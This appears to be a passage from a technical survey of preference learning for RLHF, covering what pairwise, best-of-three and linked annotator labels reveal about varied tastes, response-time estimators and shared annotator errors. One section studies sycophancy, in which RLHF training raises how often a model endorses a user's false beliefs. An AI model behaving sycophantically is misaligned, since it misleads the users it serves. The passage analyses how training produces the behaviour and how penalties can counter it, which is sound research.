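| equal | entries of +1 or −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
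| equal | random | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| random | entries of +1 or −1 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| random | random | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| random | independent | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When the means are equal, training on pairs does no better than guessing. But when they differ, the probit trained on pairs does much better than the theorem might suggest, and in one design it matches the best-of-three version. This makes sense because ten responses have 53 unknowns and 45 pairwise shares, which leaves only eight unknowns free. When utilities are independent, the same probit does worse than the logit because it fits correlations that don't exist.

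On real data, the gains over the logit were small. The largest was on a set of sushi rankings in which everyone ranked every item. There, the best-of-three probit was right 68 per cent of the time and the logit 66 per cent. On the other sushi data, on ratings of jokes, and on film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens, their accuracy differed by about a point or less. The probit trained on pairs was up to five points worse than the logit. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small gains to strong mean effects, meaning that people largely agree about which items are better, so a model without correlations already predicts most of what is predictable. None of the datasets contained responses from language models.

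Correlation matters more when a system offers several options at once. Under the logit, the best two-item sushi menu is fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. Under the best-of-three probit, sea urchin replaces the fatty tuna because it is divisive but tends to appeal to people who don't like tuna. A lab that wants a single response for everyone needs only average utilities, so not knowing Σ matters to it mainly because this leaves the gaps between those averages uncertain.

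### What anonymous pairs do reveal

Econometricians have proved that, under certain conditions, choice data can identify the whole distribution of tastes in a population. The counterexamples violate those conditions, so the theorems do not contradict these results.

Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem by Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari (2012) for the mixed logit with linear utility. One choice per person identifies the distribution of tastes if:

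- there are at least three options;
- the features of each option can take any value in some region around zero;
- tastes are independent of the features;
- the distribution doesn't have extremely heavy tails.

The first condition is there because of the shape of the logit curve. Suppose one option has utility u and the others have utility zero. With J options, its probability for small u is roughly

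p + p(1 − p)u + ½p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)u², where p = 1/J.

With two options, p is one half, so the u² term vanishes and the average over people doesn't depend on the variance of u. With three options, it is u²/27. In the population divided over length, a long response wins 42.5 per cent of the time against two short ones, compared with 33.3 per cent if nobody cared about length.

The same expansion shows that pairs do contain information about the mean. If z is small, the share who pick A is about ½ + E[β] · z/4, whatever the distribution of tastes. In the example with β and −β, the mean is zero for every β, so only the spread of tastes is missing from the pairs. With linear utility, a lab could in principle recover average utility from anonymous pairs by comparing responses that hardly differ.

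This would take a lot of labels. In the earlier example of a blunt response and a tactful one, disagreement shrank the fitted gap from 1 to 0.61. If the two responses differed a fifth as much in tone, the fitted gap would be about 97 per cent of the true one. But the true gap would also be a fifth as large, so measuring it with the same relative precision would take over 20 times as many labels.

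Two other theorems, by Ichimura and Thompson (1998) and by Gautier and Kitamura (2013), identify the distribution of tastes from choices between only two options. Both require features that vary over their whole possible range, independently of tastes. They also require all taste vectors to lie on one side of some plane through the origin, which holds if everyone agrees on the direction of at least one feature, such as preferring a lower price. This rules out the mixture of β and −β. Pairwise shares depend on the density of tastes f only through f(β) − f(−β). If nobody's tastes are the opposite of anyone else's, one of the two terms is always zero, so f can be recovered from the difference.

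A lab could create a feature like price by offering annotators a random payment to choose one of the responses. The share who still refuse at each payment would show how strongly people object, but only if the payments are large enough. In the example where 30 per cent of people dislike a response by 10 units of utility, payments worth up to 5 units would hardly change their choices, so the lab still couldn't tell a dislike of 10 from a dislike of 20.

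Text embeddings probably don't meet these conditions. Replacing "Zuma" with "Ramaphosa" in the answer to the question about South Africa's president may hardly change the embedding, but one version is right and the other is wrong. Small differences in features can therefore come with large differences in utility, which is a problem for any method that relies on near-identical pairs. Features also tend to move together, so some combinations never occur. For example, longer answers usually contain more detail. Independence is doubtful in datasets like PRISM, where annotators wrote their own prompts. Accuracy is the most plausible feature that everyone likes, but annotators often can't observe it.

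Chidambaram and colleagues tested the value of a third option on simulated users who chose between short phrases about personality. Each user gave one label and belonged to one of three types, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. They trained a separate language model for each type they inferred, using an expectation-maximisation version of DPO. With three-way labels, the best model for each of the two opposed types predicted choices with 58 per cent accuracy, up from 52 and 55 per cent with pairwise labels. When the types were known during training, accuracy was 76 and 77 per cent, so three-way labels closed only a small part of the gap. Simple trait scores for each phrase determined utility, which makes this an easier case than free text.

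### Average utility without shared features

Without linear utility, even the average is out of reach. Gölz and colleagues prove a limit on what any method can achieve with anonymous pairs, however many it has. As *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* restates it, the worst-case distortion is at least

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

with utilities and k scaled as before. This is 1.08 for k = 1 and 2.53 for k = 5.

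A simple population reproduces the formula. Let k be 5, and suppose 1 per cent of people give response B a utility of 1 and all other responses zero. The other 99 per cent give B zero and all other responses about 0.004. The 1 per cent almost always choose B, and the rest choose it just under half the time, so B wins half of its comparisons. Everyone is indifferent between the other responses, so those comparisons are also even. B has 2.53 times the average utility of any other response, but because every comparison is a tie, a lab choosing among hundreds of responses would almost certainly fail to pick it.

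Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. With at least two responses and two types of user, no method can use anonymous labels to rank responses by average reward correctly for every possible population. Both results allow any utility for any response. Comparing near-identical responses doesn't help because there may be no intermediate responses between A and B through which a lab could add up small gaps.

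### Two labels from the same person

The impossibility results for pairs assume that the lab can't link labels. Suppose an annotator makes two comparisons, and that the utility differences, including noise, are normal with mean zero and correlation ρ. Plot the two differences and rescale the plane so that the cloud of people is round. The two lines that separate the choices now cross at an angle θ with cos θ = ρ. A person's two answers fall on opposite sides in two wedges, each with angle θ, which together contain a fraction θ/π of the population. The answers therefore fall on the same side with probability

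1 − θ/π = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

When ρ = 0.5, an annotator's two answers agree with probability 0.667, compared with 0.5 if they were uncorrelated. The answers to each comparison on its own still split 50/50. With two labels from each of 1,000 annotators, a lab could estimate ρ with a standard error of about 0.04.

The lack of a link between the same person's choices hides the correlation more than the pairwise format does. A best-of-three label works partly because someone who picks A has made two linked choices, A over B and A over C. But both choices come from a single moment. Linked labels from the same person on separate prompts also show whether the correlation lasts, which matters for telling stable tastes from a passing mood.

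The simplest version asks the same annotator the same question twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that the lasting part of disagreement is twice the difference between how often two annotators disagree and how often one annotator's two answers differ. In the population divided over length, two people disagree 50 per cent of the time and one person's two answers differ 21 per cent of the time. If everyone were simply unsure, both figures would be 50 per cent. An even split can also mean that people have no preference and the interface forces them to choose. Repeated questions don't reveal how many people are in this position, but the paper shows that an option to abstain does. Its tests use only synthetic data, and the method assumes that an annotator's second answer doesn't depend on the first, which is doubtful if they remember the question.

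Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to correct DPO. They approximate the share who pick A by

F(m) + ½F″(m) · V,

where m is the average utility gap and V is its variance across people. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term. The covariance between one person's two answers to the same question, divided by F′(m)², gives an estimate of V. The approximation is good when people differ only a little. In the population divided over length, it gives a variance of 2.3, while the true value is 4.

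An exact correction is possible with more information about annotators, if every type of user labels every pair and we keep only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the logit, a person's odds of picking A over B are e^d, where d is their utility gap between the two. The odds that everyone picks A rather than everyone picking B are the product of the individual odds, which is e to the sum of the gaps. Dividing the log of these odds by the number of types gives the average gap.

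Discarding the pairs on which types disagree can waste nearly all the data. Suppose there are ten equally common types, and seven like a response by 1 while three dislike it by 10. The method gives the correct average, −2.3, but all ten types agree on only about one pair in 10,000. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and converges to the right answer must discard the disagreements. They suggest instead training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

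They also tested the exact correction by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on simulated labels from three types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. With the correction, the reward model agreed with average utility in 93.9 per cent of test pairs, compared with 89.6 per cent for the pooled fit. For DPO the figures were 71.7 and 67.4 per cent. However, they redrew the three types' labels for each pair until all three agreed, so the corrected method lost no pairs to disagreement, whereas a real lab would have to pay for the extra labels.

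Learning each annotator's tastes separately takes many more labels per person than learning how tastes vary across the population. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that it takes at least as many different comparisons per person as there are features, which would mean 4,096 for a typical final layer. Two labels per person are enough to learn the covariance matrix of tastes, Σ_β, if utility is linear and the comparisons cover enough small feature differences. For small differences z₁ and z₂, the covariance between a person's two answers is about z₁ᵀΣ_βz₂/16.

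Even with many labels per person, inferring types can bring only a small benefit. In a test with simulated users from four countries, who each answered 32 survey questions, the method that inferred types averaged 73.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.0 per cent for ordinary DPO.

### Response times

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Federico Echenique, Alireza Fallah, Baihe Huang and Michael Jordan propose recovering average utility from anonymous labels by also recording how long each choice took. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. While an annotator compares responses A and B, their evidence follows a continuous-time random walk whose drift v is the difference in utility. The annotator chooses A if the evidence reaches a boundary b and B if it reaches −b. The probability of choosing A is F(2bv), so the choices alone follow a logit.

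People with strong preferences usually decide faster. If b is one half in the earlier example, where 70 per cent of people like a response by 1 and 30 per cent dislike it by 10, opponents take 0.05 time units on average and supporters take 0.23. If the opponents disliked it by 20 instead, their choices would hardly change, but they would decide twice as fast.

The estimator multiplies each choice, coded +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on its response time, and averages the results. The weights make the expected weighted choice of a person with drift v exactly v, so the average converges to average utility whatever the distribution of tastes. With b = 1, a choice after 0.25 time units gets a weight of 3, one after 1 unit gets 0.16 and one after 2 units gets 0.004. If utility is linear, the method regresses the weighted choices on the feature differences.

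The lab also has to estimate b, which it can do from the fastest responses. As λ grows, the average of e^(−λT) over response times T depends increasingly on the fastest choices, and its negative logarithm, divided by √(2λ), approaches b. (This λ is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The estimate converges slowly, so Echenique and colleagues combine the values at λ and 4λ to cancel the largest part of the error.

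The method assumes that every annotator has the same boundary, b. Careful readers have a higher b than skimmers, and if b varies, its estimate converges to the lowest value in the population. The lab can estimate separate boundaries for groups it can observe, such as users of different interfaces, but not for individuals with one label each. The basic method also assumes that the recorded time includes only deliberation. Even a constant reading time makes the estimate of b diverge. The paper corrects for a delay that is the same for every choice, but leaves random delays to future work. In preference data, reading time depends on the length of the responses and on the reader. The paper proposes adding length as a feature in the utility difference, but this would mix the effort of reading a response with how much people like it.

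On simulated data that satisfied the assumptions, the error of the new estimator kept falling as the sample grew, while the error of the pooled logit levelled off. The researchers also used a real dataset in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They fitted a separate logit for each person and treated the average of the estimated tastes as the truth. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the direction of the response-time estimate was about 4 degrees from that average, compared with about 6.5 degrees for the pooled logit. The improvement is modest, and the problem has two features and options that people can read at a glance. The experiment also doesn't test the method on preference labels, since standard datasets for language models don't record response times.

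Annotators may also choose quickly out of carelessness. If they glance at the two emails and immediately pick the one with the invented legal clause, the estimator counts the quick choice as a strong preference for that email.

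## The view that shared errors pass for preferences

Linked labels, best-of-three labels and response times help a lab learn how annotators differ, but not with an error that every annotator makes. If everyone who compares the two emails believes the invented clause, they will agree with each other, give the same answer when asked again, and perhaps decide quickly.

### Why labels can't reveal a common distortion

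Write annotator i's utility for a response as

r(x, y) + h(x, y) + t_i(x, y) + noise,

where r is the average utility people would have without the error, h is the distortion they share, and t_i is annotator i's own deviation in taste. Now take any function of the prompt and response, add it to r and subtract it from h. Nobody's utility changes, so the probability of every label stays the same. This holds for pairs, for rankings and for any sequence of linked labels. Unlimited data can therefore determine at most r + h. A mixed logit doesn't help, however flexible its distribution of tastes, because that distribution describes the t_i and its mean is r + h.

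In the email example, r favours A by 0.4 and h favours B by 0.6. The labels would look the same if nobody had made a mistake and people preferred B by 0.2.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a version of this for annotators with different biases. Each annotator adds a personal bias to every response that has some declared attribute, such as being long. If all these biases rise by c and the reward for the attribute falls by c, no choice probability changes. The labels therefore fix the differences between annotators' biases but not their average. (Even this requires a chain of shared comparisons linking the annotators, in which one response has the attribute and the other lacks it.)

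Suppose one group of annotators favours the longer of two otherwise equal responses by 0.9 and another group favours it by 0.5. Length might be worth 0.5, with biases of 0.4 and 0, or it might be worth nothing, with biases of 0.9 and 0.5. The labels show only that the groups differ by 0.4, and that difference could be one of taste rather than bias.

Ferrara and colleagues tested their method on simulated annotators with planted biases. Each response ended with a signature, and the 60 annotators favoured names associated with women by about 1.0 on average. A small model initially used such names half the time. This rose to 96 per cent after ordinary DPO, and to 55 per cent when the training included a bias term. Across two attributes and two models, the bias term removed 81 to 95 per cent of the shift. A method that gives more weight to poorly served groups removed only 4 to 18 per cent, because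 it responds to disagreement between groups and the groups shared much of the bias.

This counts as a success only because the researchers knew that the preference for certain names was a bias. If the simulated annotators had really valued those signatures, the labels would have been the same and the method would still have removed the preference. With real annotators, DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens, and the bias term removed about half the increase. Longer answers are sometimes better, so nobody can say whether half was too much or too little. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of level a normative decision that the labels don't determine.

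### From a shifted label to a shifted policy

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model of stressed raters shows how a small shared error could cause a larger change in a policy's behaviour. In the earlier example, a 15-point shift in a fifth of the labels raised the probability of choosing one response from 50 to 53 per cent and the fitted reward gap from zero to 0.12. Suppose the shift favours responses that offer immediate emotional validation. With the KL penalty λ at 0.1, the policy's odds of producing such a response rise by a factor of exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. A policy that would otherwise have produced it half the time would then do so 77 per cent of the time.

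Checking whether raters agree would not catch this, because the labels of raters who work under the same conditions shift together. But the paper presents a hypothesis, and its numbers are illustrative. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference labels in this way. The result also depends heavily on the assumed values. If stress affected 5 per cent of labels instead of 20, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.35.

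### Sycophancy

There is better evidence for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases it. Let A equal 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(r/λ)/Z, so its rate of agreement is the reference model's average of A · exp(r/λ), divided by Z. Z is itself the reference model's average of exp(r/λ). Subtracting the original rate of agreement gives

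change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/λ)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the reference model's responses. Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average exp(r/λ) than correcting ones. If the reference model endorses a false belief 10 per cent of the time and every agreeing response scores 0.12 higher, training with λ = 0.1 raises the rate to 27 per cent.

When λ is large, only the average rewards matter, but when it is small, a few responses with very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose all corrections score 0, while 99 per cent of agreeing responses score −0.1 and the other 1 per cent score 1. Agreeing responses score lower on average, and with λ = 1, training makes them slightly rarer. With λ = 0.1, the few high-scoring responses raise the share of agreeing responses from 10 per cent to 96 per cent.

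Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to the labels. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing one. This average can favour one kind of response while most labels favour the other. Suppose nine tenths of corrections are ordinary and the rest are excellent, and agreeing responses win 58 per cent of the time against the ordinary ones and 2 per cent against the excellent ones. Agreeing responses then win 52 per cent of labels overall, but the average log-odds is −0.10, so the average reward is higher for correcting responses.

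The researchers tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated and scored 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on these prompts and fell on the others.

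The test confirms that reward gaps predict behaviour. It provides less evidence about where the gaps come from, because the researchers scored responses with finished reward models and didn't examine the labels used to train them. A reward model that can't identify the right answer could also score an endorsement higher because it sounds helpful. For the labels, Shapira and colleagues rely on earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. On most of the prompts, the correction received the higher reward.

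Annotators might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the effect of shared misconceptions is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as in PRISM. A lab could test this by having other people label the same prompts and responses. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the policy that stops agreement from rising, which means subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses. In the example with a constant gap, the penalty is 0.12. Applying it requires a way to detect agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false, and preference labels provide neither.

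### Inconsistent ratings and the effect of filtering

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for errors by finding annotators who contradicted themselves. They used two datasets with ratings on scales that start at 0 or 1 and end at 100. In PRISM, some annotators rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which repeated scores differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 25 had no real preference behind them. Since they selected only inconsistent cases, these figures don't show how common such ratings are.

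The other dataset comes from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*. There, 100 American annotators each rated how harmful 150 prompts were. No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts that they considered equivalent:

| Topic of the two prompts | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
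|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' education | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding flaws in software | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

The last two rows show the difference between unstable judgement and shared error. About the same proportion of annotators gave very different ratings in both, but for the software prompts the changes went in both directions and the average hardly moved. For the reactor prompts, the average fell by 15 points. Adding more annotators would cancel out the inconsistency in the software ratings but not the shift in the reactor ratings. However, the reactor result comes from a single pair of prompts that one researcher judged equivalent. The first tells the reader to ignore alarms and the second to suppress automatic shutdown, so some annotators may reasonably have rated them differently.

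The paper's main claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. The appendix supports smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6. Using only consistent annotators flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or 11 per cent, and using only inconsistent ones flipped 11 labels. The 18.6 per cent figure seems to come from adding these two counts.

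Some flips would happen with any filter, because the dataset includes many borderline prompts by design. If 55 of 100 annotators rate a prompt above 50, a random 50 of the 100 will have a majority below 50 about 12 per cent of the time. The paper reports no comparison with random halves. Chance alone can't explain the 13-point gap, but the way the researchers measured inconsistency might.

They grouped prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and divided the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance expected if the same annotator's ratings were grouped at random. They treated a high ratio as inconsistency. Suppose one annotator judges by topic and rates everything about children 90 and everything about privacy 30. Another judges each prompt by its content and rates harmless ones 10 and harmful ones 90, whatever the theme. The first has a ratio of 0 and the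 second a ratio of about 1. Filtering would keep the first and drop the second, even though both could give exactly the same ratings a year later.

This may be why the "consistent" half gave higher harm ratings, since people who treat a whole topic as dangerous also give its harmless prompts high harm ratings. The filtering result is therefore at least partly a selection effect. It also can't reveal an error common to both halves, because such an error cancels out when they are compared. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks miss people who misread a criterion the same way every time, such as an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

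### Comparing populations on the same items

Cultural assumptions are a likely source of shared error, and a lab can look for them by giving the same items to different populations. If each group labelled different prompts, the lab couldn't separate the groups' views from the prompts' content. In PluriHarms, every annotator rated every prompt, but the comparison is within one country. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal annotators gave lower ones. These traits explained only 2.3 per cent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 per cent with interactions between traits. Differences between prompts explained much more.

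Even this small effect would partly disappear in preference labels, because general strictness cancels in comparisons. Any tendency of a group to react more strongly to particular content would remain, and Li and colleagues found small effects of this kind. For example, annotators' ethnicity, sexual orientation and political affiliation each slightly changed how much weight they gave to harm to children.

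There is less evidence across countries. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Santy and colleagues showing that language datasets and models align most closely with the judgements of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. This suggests that the choice of annotators matters, but it doesn't show whose judgement is wrong. In the email example, two workplace cultures might differ by 0.2 in how much they dislike bluntness. Comparing them would reveal this difference, which is probably one of taste, but not the invented clause, which annotators from both cultures missed.

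### Instruments and control functions

Economists have long dealt with unobservables that affect everyone's choices in the same direction. Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes (1995) studied the American car market, where buyers can see a car's style but the data don't record it. Stylish cars also cost more. A plain logit therefore makes buyers look less bothered by high prices than they are, because part of what it attributes to price is the appeal of style. The standard correction works as follows:

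1. Find the average utility of each car that makes the model reproduce its market share. In a plain logit, this is the log of the car's share minus the log of the share who buy nothing.
2. Write this average utility as a linear function of price and recorded features, plus an unobserved quality term.
3. Estimate the effect of price using instruments, which are variables that move price but are unrelated to the unobserved quality. An example is the features of rival cars, since a car with close rivals can't charge as much.

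Amil Petrin and Kenneth Train developed an alternative called the control function. The analyst regresses price on the instruments and recorded features, then adds the residual to the logit as an extra variable. The residual is the part of the price that those variables don't explain, so it carries information about the missing quality. The method works if price is unrelated to the missing quality after controlling for the residual. *Omitted Product Attributes in Discrete Choice Models* (Petrin and Train, 2003) applies it to households' choices among cable, satellite and antenna television. The correction substantially raised the estimated response to price, and a method that gives each product its own constant produced very similar results.

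Both approaches usually assume that unobserved quality simply adds to utility. In *Identification and Estimation in Discrete Choice Demand Models when Endogenous Variables Interact with the Error*, Gandhi, Kim and Petrin (2011) rejected this assumption in the 1995 car data. When they let quality change the effect of price, their estimates showed demand to be significantly more sensitive to price.

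In preference data, length could correspond to price and accuracy to style. If longer answers tend to be more accurate and the features capture accuracy poorly, the reward model's estimated weight on length will include some of the effect of accuracy. A lab can correct this more easily than car economists could, because it produces the answers itself. It can write short and long versions of the same answer, with the same facts, and show annotators a random pair.

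But this measures how length affects labels, not whether it should. If annotators mistake length for effort, the estimated value of length will include their mistake. Instruments separate the effect of a feature from the effects of whatever accompanies it, but using them still means treating people's choices as the standard of what people want. Economists who study cars, for example, don't ask whether buyers are wrong to care about style.

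### What could serve as an instrument in annotation

To learn about the error, a lab has to vary something that changes the error but not the quality of the responses. Randomising the order of the responses is the cleanest case. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A are 0.7 when it is on the left and 0.1 when it is on the right. Half the difference, 0.3, is the bias towards the left, and the average, 0.4, is the preference without that bias. This works because we know that an unbiased annotator would give the same answer in both positions.

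Other conditions have no such neutral point. A lab could measure the effect of formatting by showing half its annotators plain text instead of formatted text and comparing the labels. But headings and lists can make an answer easier to follow, so plain text isn't obviously the correct condition. The effect of instructions is even harder to interpret, because telling people to ignore length may remove a bias or may make them penalise answers that are long for good reason.

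Workload is a promising factor to test because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis makes a clear prediction about it. They suggest checking whether labels drift with time on task, recent exposure to distressing prompts, or changes in the rubric. These often change along with the prompts, so a stronger design would assign breaks and batches at random. If strain shifted the probability of a choice from 50 to 65 per cent, about 220 independent labels in each condition would be enough to detect the shift nine times out of ten. Labels clustered by annotator would require a larger sample. The experiment would not remove other errors that rested annotators could still share.

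A more direct approach is to vary what annotators know. Half of the annotators comparing the two emails could see a note saying that the cited clause doesn't exist. Both groups come from the same population, so their tastes should match. If the log-odds of choosing A were −0.2 without the note and 0.4 with it, the difference of 0.6 would measure the effect of the false belief. The note might also draw attention to B's faults in general. The lab could check for this by giving other pairs notes that confirm true claims.

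Experiments of this kind find only errors that respond to the change. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this for a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but the person recognises only 90 per cent of its successes and mistakes 30 per cent of its failures for successes. They will choose exactly as an unbiased person would if the option succeeded 60 per cent of the time, so an observer cannot tell the two people apart, however long they watch.

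An intervention can expose confirmation bias, in which people discount results that contradict what they already believe. If the observer makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person gives it up, while someone who firmly believes it is good tends to keep choosing it. The same test can miss a fixed bias. For example, someone who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure reacts to forced failures just as an unbiased person would. Annotators don't learn from rewards this way, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. But Biechy and colleagues' distinction still matters, because a habit that annotators keep under every instruction and workload won't appear as a difference between conditions.

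### What trusted labels add

Econometricians also use validation samples, in which they measure some cases with a more reliable method. For preference data, a lab would pay for careful labels on a random subset of pairs. If the careful labels follow r and the ordinary ones follow r + h, the difference between their log-odds is an estimate of h. The lab can then model h using a few features, such as length and number of citations, and subtract the estimate from the reward on all prompts.

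Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted labels from unbiased annotators to estimate the average bias, the one quantity their method can't learn from ordinary labels. The number needed depends on the size of the distortion. With plentiful ordinary labels and nearly even pairs, detecting a distortion of 0.6 nine times out of ten takes about 120 independent trusted labels. Detecting the 0.12 in the rater-stress example takes about 2,900. Correcting a distortion is harder than detecting it, because the policy amplifies whatever error remains. Even 1,600 trusted labels leave a standard error of 0.05 in the estimated distortion, which at λ = 0.1 typically changes the policy's odds by a factor of 1.65.

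The sample also has to be free of the error the lab wants to remove. Lawyers would notice the invented clause, but they may overrate confident prose as other annotators do, and the comparison would then miss that error. Their tastes may also differ from users' tastes. If lawyers like formal emails more than users do, subtracting the difference would make the reward too formal. For factual errors, it is therefore safer to give ordinary annotators the facts than to replace them with experts.

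A lab can instead write down its standard. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models that use a grader to score responses on each item of a rubric and learn the items' weights from preference labels. If sycophancy is an item, developers can see how it affects the reward and change its weight. They can also constrain the weight's sign, so that the labels determine how heavily sycophancy counts against a response but can never make it count in favour. This relies on the grader recognising sycophancy. Even a large penalty can leave the more sycophantic response ahead if the grader gives it the lower sycophancy score.

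### An error by whose standard?

All these remedies bring in something from outside the labels. Critics of this view can reply that, without an outside standard, it is meaningless to call a shared judgement an error. If every annotator prefers longer answers, perhaps people want longer answers, and the "distortion" is only the researcher's own taste.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make the most general version of this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, the process that turns what people want into what they do. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. An annotator who picks B may want B and choose well, or may want A and reliably choose the option they want less.

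A preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second story, because reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour and takes hardly any longer to describe. Under some of the simplest explanations, people always do exactly what they want, which leaves no room for error. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that separating wants from mistakes requires normative assumptions that can't come from observation. They add that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

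How much this matters depends on the kind of error. For the invented clause, the lab can check a legal database and need only assume that people would rather not cite a law that doesn't exist. For sycophancy, it can check whether the user is wrong, but not how gently a response should correct them. Length, formatting and tone have no such facts to check, so the best available test may be to explain the suspected bias to the annotators, give them time and let them revise their labels. If they change their minds, the lab has grounds for calling the first answer a mistake, but if they still prefer the longer response, it needs some other reason to overrule them.

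## How much dependence real preference data contain

How much any of the four views matters in practice depends on the strength of the dependence between real labels. To measure that dependence, a researcher needs several people to label the same pair, each person to label many pairs, and a record of who gave which label. Few public datasets have all three. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the available RLHF datasets typically contain prompts, responses and labels, and often timestamps, but don't reliably identify the raters.

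### Prompts

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users write their own prompts and vote between two models' answers. Lee tested whether these votes cluster by prompt, using 34 model pairs that each had at least 200 decisive votes. Allowing for correlation within prompts left the standard errors almost unchanged. The median ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors was 1.000, and the 99th percentile was below 1.001.

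This result was almost inevitable, because over 99.9 per cent of the clusters contained a single vote and only one contained two. Clustering has no effect on single votes, so the test would have come out the same even if votes on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.9.

The test also doesn't measure dependence from shared annotators or culture, because it puts one user's votes on fifty prompts into fifty separate clusters. Its results don't carry over to training sets either. Lee defines a cluster as one prompt and one pair of models, which suits a comparison of two models, but a reward model learns from all the comparisons on a prompt, including those made by splitting one annotator's ranking into pairs. Some public datasets repeat prompts heavily. In Pick-a-Pic, a collection of preferences between generated images, Lee counts 5,016 combinations of a prompt and a model pair with at least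 ten decisive votes each.

Lee also reports that win rates vary about 1.5 times as much between prompts in Chatbot Arena as in MT-Bench, a benchmark with fixed questions and several votes on each. This is weak evidence that prompts matter more in the Arena, because some of the difference would appear even if prompts had no effect. With one vote per prompt, as in the Arena, every win rate is 0 or 1, while an average of several votes varies less by chance.

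*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven students of English and psychology each compare the same 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a model with extra training in reasoning (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and the other from a counterpart without it (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). The correlation between two students' overall preferences on the same pair was only 0.030. With seven votes per pair, this gives a design effect of 1.18, so clustering by pair reduces the 420 votes to the equivalent of about 356 independent votes.

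Votes on the same pair can correlate because one story is better or because annotators misjudge the pair in the same way. Unless these two causes offset each other, shared errors that vary from pair to pair can contribute only a little to a total correlation of 0.03. But the stories in each pair were of similar quality, and fiction gives annotators few factual errors to miss, such as the invented clause in the email example. An error that favours the same model in every pair would not appear in this correlation, because it raises that model's win rate across all pairs.

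### Annotators

The researchers also modelled the log-odds of choosing the reasoning model's story as an average plus random terms for the pair and the annotator. They fitted this model separately to six questions about the stories in each of three match-ups. The annotator variance was larger than the pair variance in 12 of the 18 fits. For overall preference, the annotator variance ranged from 0.22 to 0.58 across the match-ups. With the logit's noise variance of 3.29, this implies an intraclass correlation between 0.06 and 0.15 for labels by the same annotator.

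This dependence changes the conclusion. GPT-5 at its default setting won 60 per cent of 140 votes against GPT-4o. Resampling only the pairs put GPT-5 ahead at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Adding annotators to the model gave a 95 per cent interval of 43 to 78 per cent, as wide as about 32 independent votes would give. An analyst who clustered only by pair would have been almost certain of a preference that could be due to which seven annotators were chosen. One of them chose the reasoning model 37 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent.

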